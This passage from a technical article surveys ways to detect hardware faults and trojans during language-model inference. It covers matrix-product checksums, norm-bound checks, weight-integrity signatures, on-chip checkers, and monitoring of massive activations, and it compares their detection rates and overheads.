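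Whether rotation would help against a faulty chip depends on the kind of error. If a multiplier returns 10 percent too much, the error is proportional to the product. In the two-number example, rotation would make the error worse, because the largest product grows from 0.6 to 1.86 and the two products partly cancel. But in a vector with thousands of entries, rotation usually makes the largest product a much smaller part of the sum, so an error in one multiplication should matter less.

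If the fault instead adds a large fixed number to the running sum, rotating the inputs makes no difference. The method also rotates vectors only before they enter a matrix. The matrix's output is in the original coordinates, so the hidden state still has its massive activations, and a large error in the output can still disrupt normalization.

### Checking matrix products

Instead of making errors less harmful, a system can try to detect them. Algorithm-based fault tolerance does this by comparing sums that have to be equal if the multiplication is correct. Suppose a chip computes

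$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these two sums gives 41 and 93, which are also the row sums of the correct result. If a fault changes 50 to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the check detects an error of 8 in that row.

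A second checksum can locate the error. It multiplies the columns by 1 and 2 before adding them, which should give 143 for the second row. The faulty row gives $43 + 2 \times 58 = 159$, a difference of 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and the system can subtract 8 there without repeating the calculation. This works if each row has at most one error.

#### Choosing a tolerance

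On a real chip, the sums rarely match exactly, because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results. The system needs a tolerance large enough to avoid false alarms but small enough to reveal faults. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates this tolerance separately for each row of the result.

In bf16, the check's tolerances are 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error. These are much tighter than an earlier method's but still let small errors through. The check detected every flip in the top five exponent bits of bf16 matrices and raised no false alarms. It slowed multiplication by 12 percent on average on Ascend chips. The check would be about 1,000 times finer if it ran before the chip rounds the result to 16 bits, but this requires access to the intermediate sums.

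Massive activations could make these tolerances too wide. To save time, Gao and colleagues don't calculate the variance $\sigma^2$ of each row directly. They use an upper limit based on the row's mean $\mu$, maximum and minimum:

$$\sigma^2 \le (\max - \mu)(\mu - \min)$$

In LLaMA2-7B, one token's massive activations become 55.1 and −32.5 after normalization. The token's mean is close to zero and its true variance is about 1, but the formula gives a variance of about 1,790, or a standard deviation of 42. For an ordinary token with a mean of zero and values between −3.5 and 3.5, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5. The tolerance grows roughly in proportion to the estimated standard deviation, so an error would have to be about 12 times larger to cause an alarm at the token with massive activations than at the ordinary one.

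This calculation suggests that the check is weakest at the tokens many models depend on most. The problem may be smaller than it looks, since moderate errors in massive activations seem to do little harm. The real data Gao and colleagues describe are model weights. These would not show the effect, because massive activations occur in the vectors the weights multiply.

#### A cheaper check

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested a simpler check. It relies on the fact that a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths:

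$$|x \cdot y| \le \|x\|\,\|y\|$$

A normalized vector with 4,096 entries has a length of 64 if all gains are 1. If the weights for one output have a length of 1, that output can't be larger than 64. A result of 10,000 must therefore be wrong, but a result of 20 that should have been 2 would pass. To save memory, the method uses a single limit for the whole matrix product, based on the longest input vector and the longest weight vector.

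Altenbernd and colleagues flipped 1 to 256 bits at a time in the outputs of matrix multiplications in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The length check had 99 percent of the detection capability of Gao and colleagues' checksums, but both methods missed some faults that changed the model's text, including flips in low-order bits. The checksums added about 6 to 13 percent to the running time, while the length check added less than 5 percent, and almost nothing in the larger models.

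The length check did much worse at the router of Mixtral-8x7B, where it kept only 55 percent of the checksums' detection capability. A small error in a router score can change which expert the model uses, and such an error is usually well below the limit.

Extreme values should affect the length check differently. RMSNorm gives vectors about the same length whether or not they contain massive activations, so matrices that receive normalized inputs have similar limits either way. But the input to the down projection isn't normalized. If one token has an entry of 500 there, as in the earlier super weight example, the limit for every token in the batch rises to at least 500 times the length of the longest weight vector. The check could therefore be very loose at the matrix where super weights occur. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the input distribution may loosen the checksum tolerances,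 but they did not measure the effect of outliers on either method.

#### Corrupted weights and unchecked operations

A checksum computed from a corrupted weight matrix will match the corrupted result. If the 8 in the example changed to 9 in memory, the chip would correctly multiply the wrong matrix, and the two sums would match. The check would detect the change only if the system had stored the row sums from a clean copy.

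Other methods check the stored weights. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports detecting up to 99 percent of single bit flips with 1 to 7.7 percent extra running time, and it can restore up to 50 damaged parameters per layer without reloading the model. RADAR, one of the methods Liu and Chen compared, stores a short signature for each group of 512 weights. In their comparison, an attacker who knew the method could avoid detection by flipping a second bit that restored the signature.

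Checks on matrix products also leave some of the arithmetic unchecked. Altenbernd and colleagues could not cover the products inside attention, because fast attention software combines several steps into one. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes a checksum for such combined steps, which detected most random bit flips in the attention layers of four models. Normalization, softmax and the other steps outside matrix products need separate checks.

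#### When the checker is on the same chip

A checksum built into a chip adds little to its area or power use. The version by Xie and colleagues for a grid of 256 × 256 MAC units increases circuit area by 1.42 percent and power by 1.79 percent. It saves energy by ignoring errors that are probably harmless. The circuit counts errors above a certain size and triggers a recalculation only when there are too many. For the less sensitive matrices, it accepts a few errors of any size.

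This is reasonable for random faults but risky against a trojan. Xie and colleagues set the thresholds using errors in random places, but a trojan's errors could be rare and not random. A chip for sensitive uses might need stricter thresholds, which would reduce the energy savings.

A more basic problem is that whoever alters the arithmetic circuits might also be able to alter the checker. Random faults rarely hit a checker because it is small, according to the study of attention layers, but its size doesn't protect it from someone who edits the design. Running every calculation twice on the same kind of chip wouldn't solve this either, since both runs could produce the same error.

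An operator could instead verify a sample of products on a chip from another supplier. The two chips would round differently, so this check would also need a tolerance. The operator could make it harder for a trojan to produce errors that cancel out by choosing the checksum weights at random for each test and keeping them secret until the first chip had returned its result. These precautions follow from how the checks work, but the studies described here did not test them against a trojan.

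### Monitoring the known constants

Massive activations are nearly constant in some models, so an operator could monitor them for changes that might indicate tampering. This is a proposal, not an established defence. The closest published method is *BitFlipScope*, which finds corrupted parameters by comparing a model's hidden states and outputs with those of a clean reference copy. Monitoring massive activations would require storing only a few numbers instead of a second model.

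In LLaMA2-7B, an alarm set five standard deviations from the average of the largest massive activation would go off if the value fell below 1,852 or rose above 3,262. It would detect a missing super weight or a severe fault in the early layers, whether the cause was in memory or in the arithmetic. Such damage usually produces gibberish anyway, so the alarm would mainly show the operator quickly where to look.

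Watching for large values in the wrong places may be more useful, since faults can do harm by creating new outliers. In the short sentence that Sun and colleagues examined in LLaMA2-7B, the largest value outside the four massive activations was 157. An alarm for values above 500 at any other position would detect an error that changed an ordinary entry to 1,000.

This second check would need very little arithmetic. A layer of LLaMA2-7B takes about 200 million multiply-accumulate steps per token, while checking the hidden state takes 4,096 comparisons. RMSNorm already reads every entry, so the system could make the comparisons at the same time. The operator would have to set the limits for each model and test them on long and varied texts, because massive activations can appear at ordinary words in Falcon-7B and some Gemma-3 models.

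Neither alarm would detect errors that stay within the normal range, such as the bit flips in the final matrix that made the model give chosen answers. The first alarm would also not work on OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.
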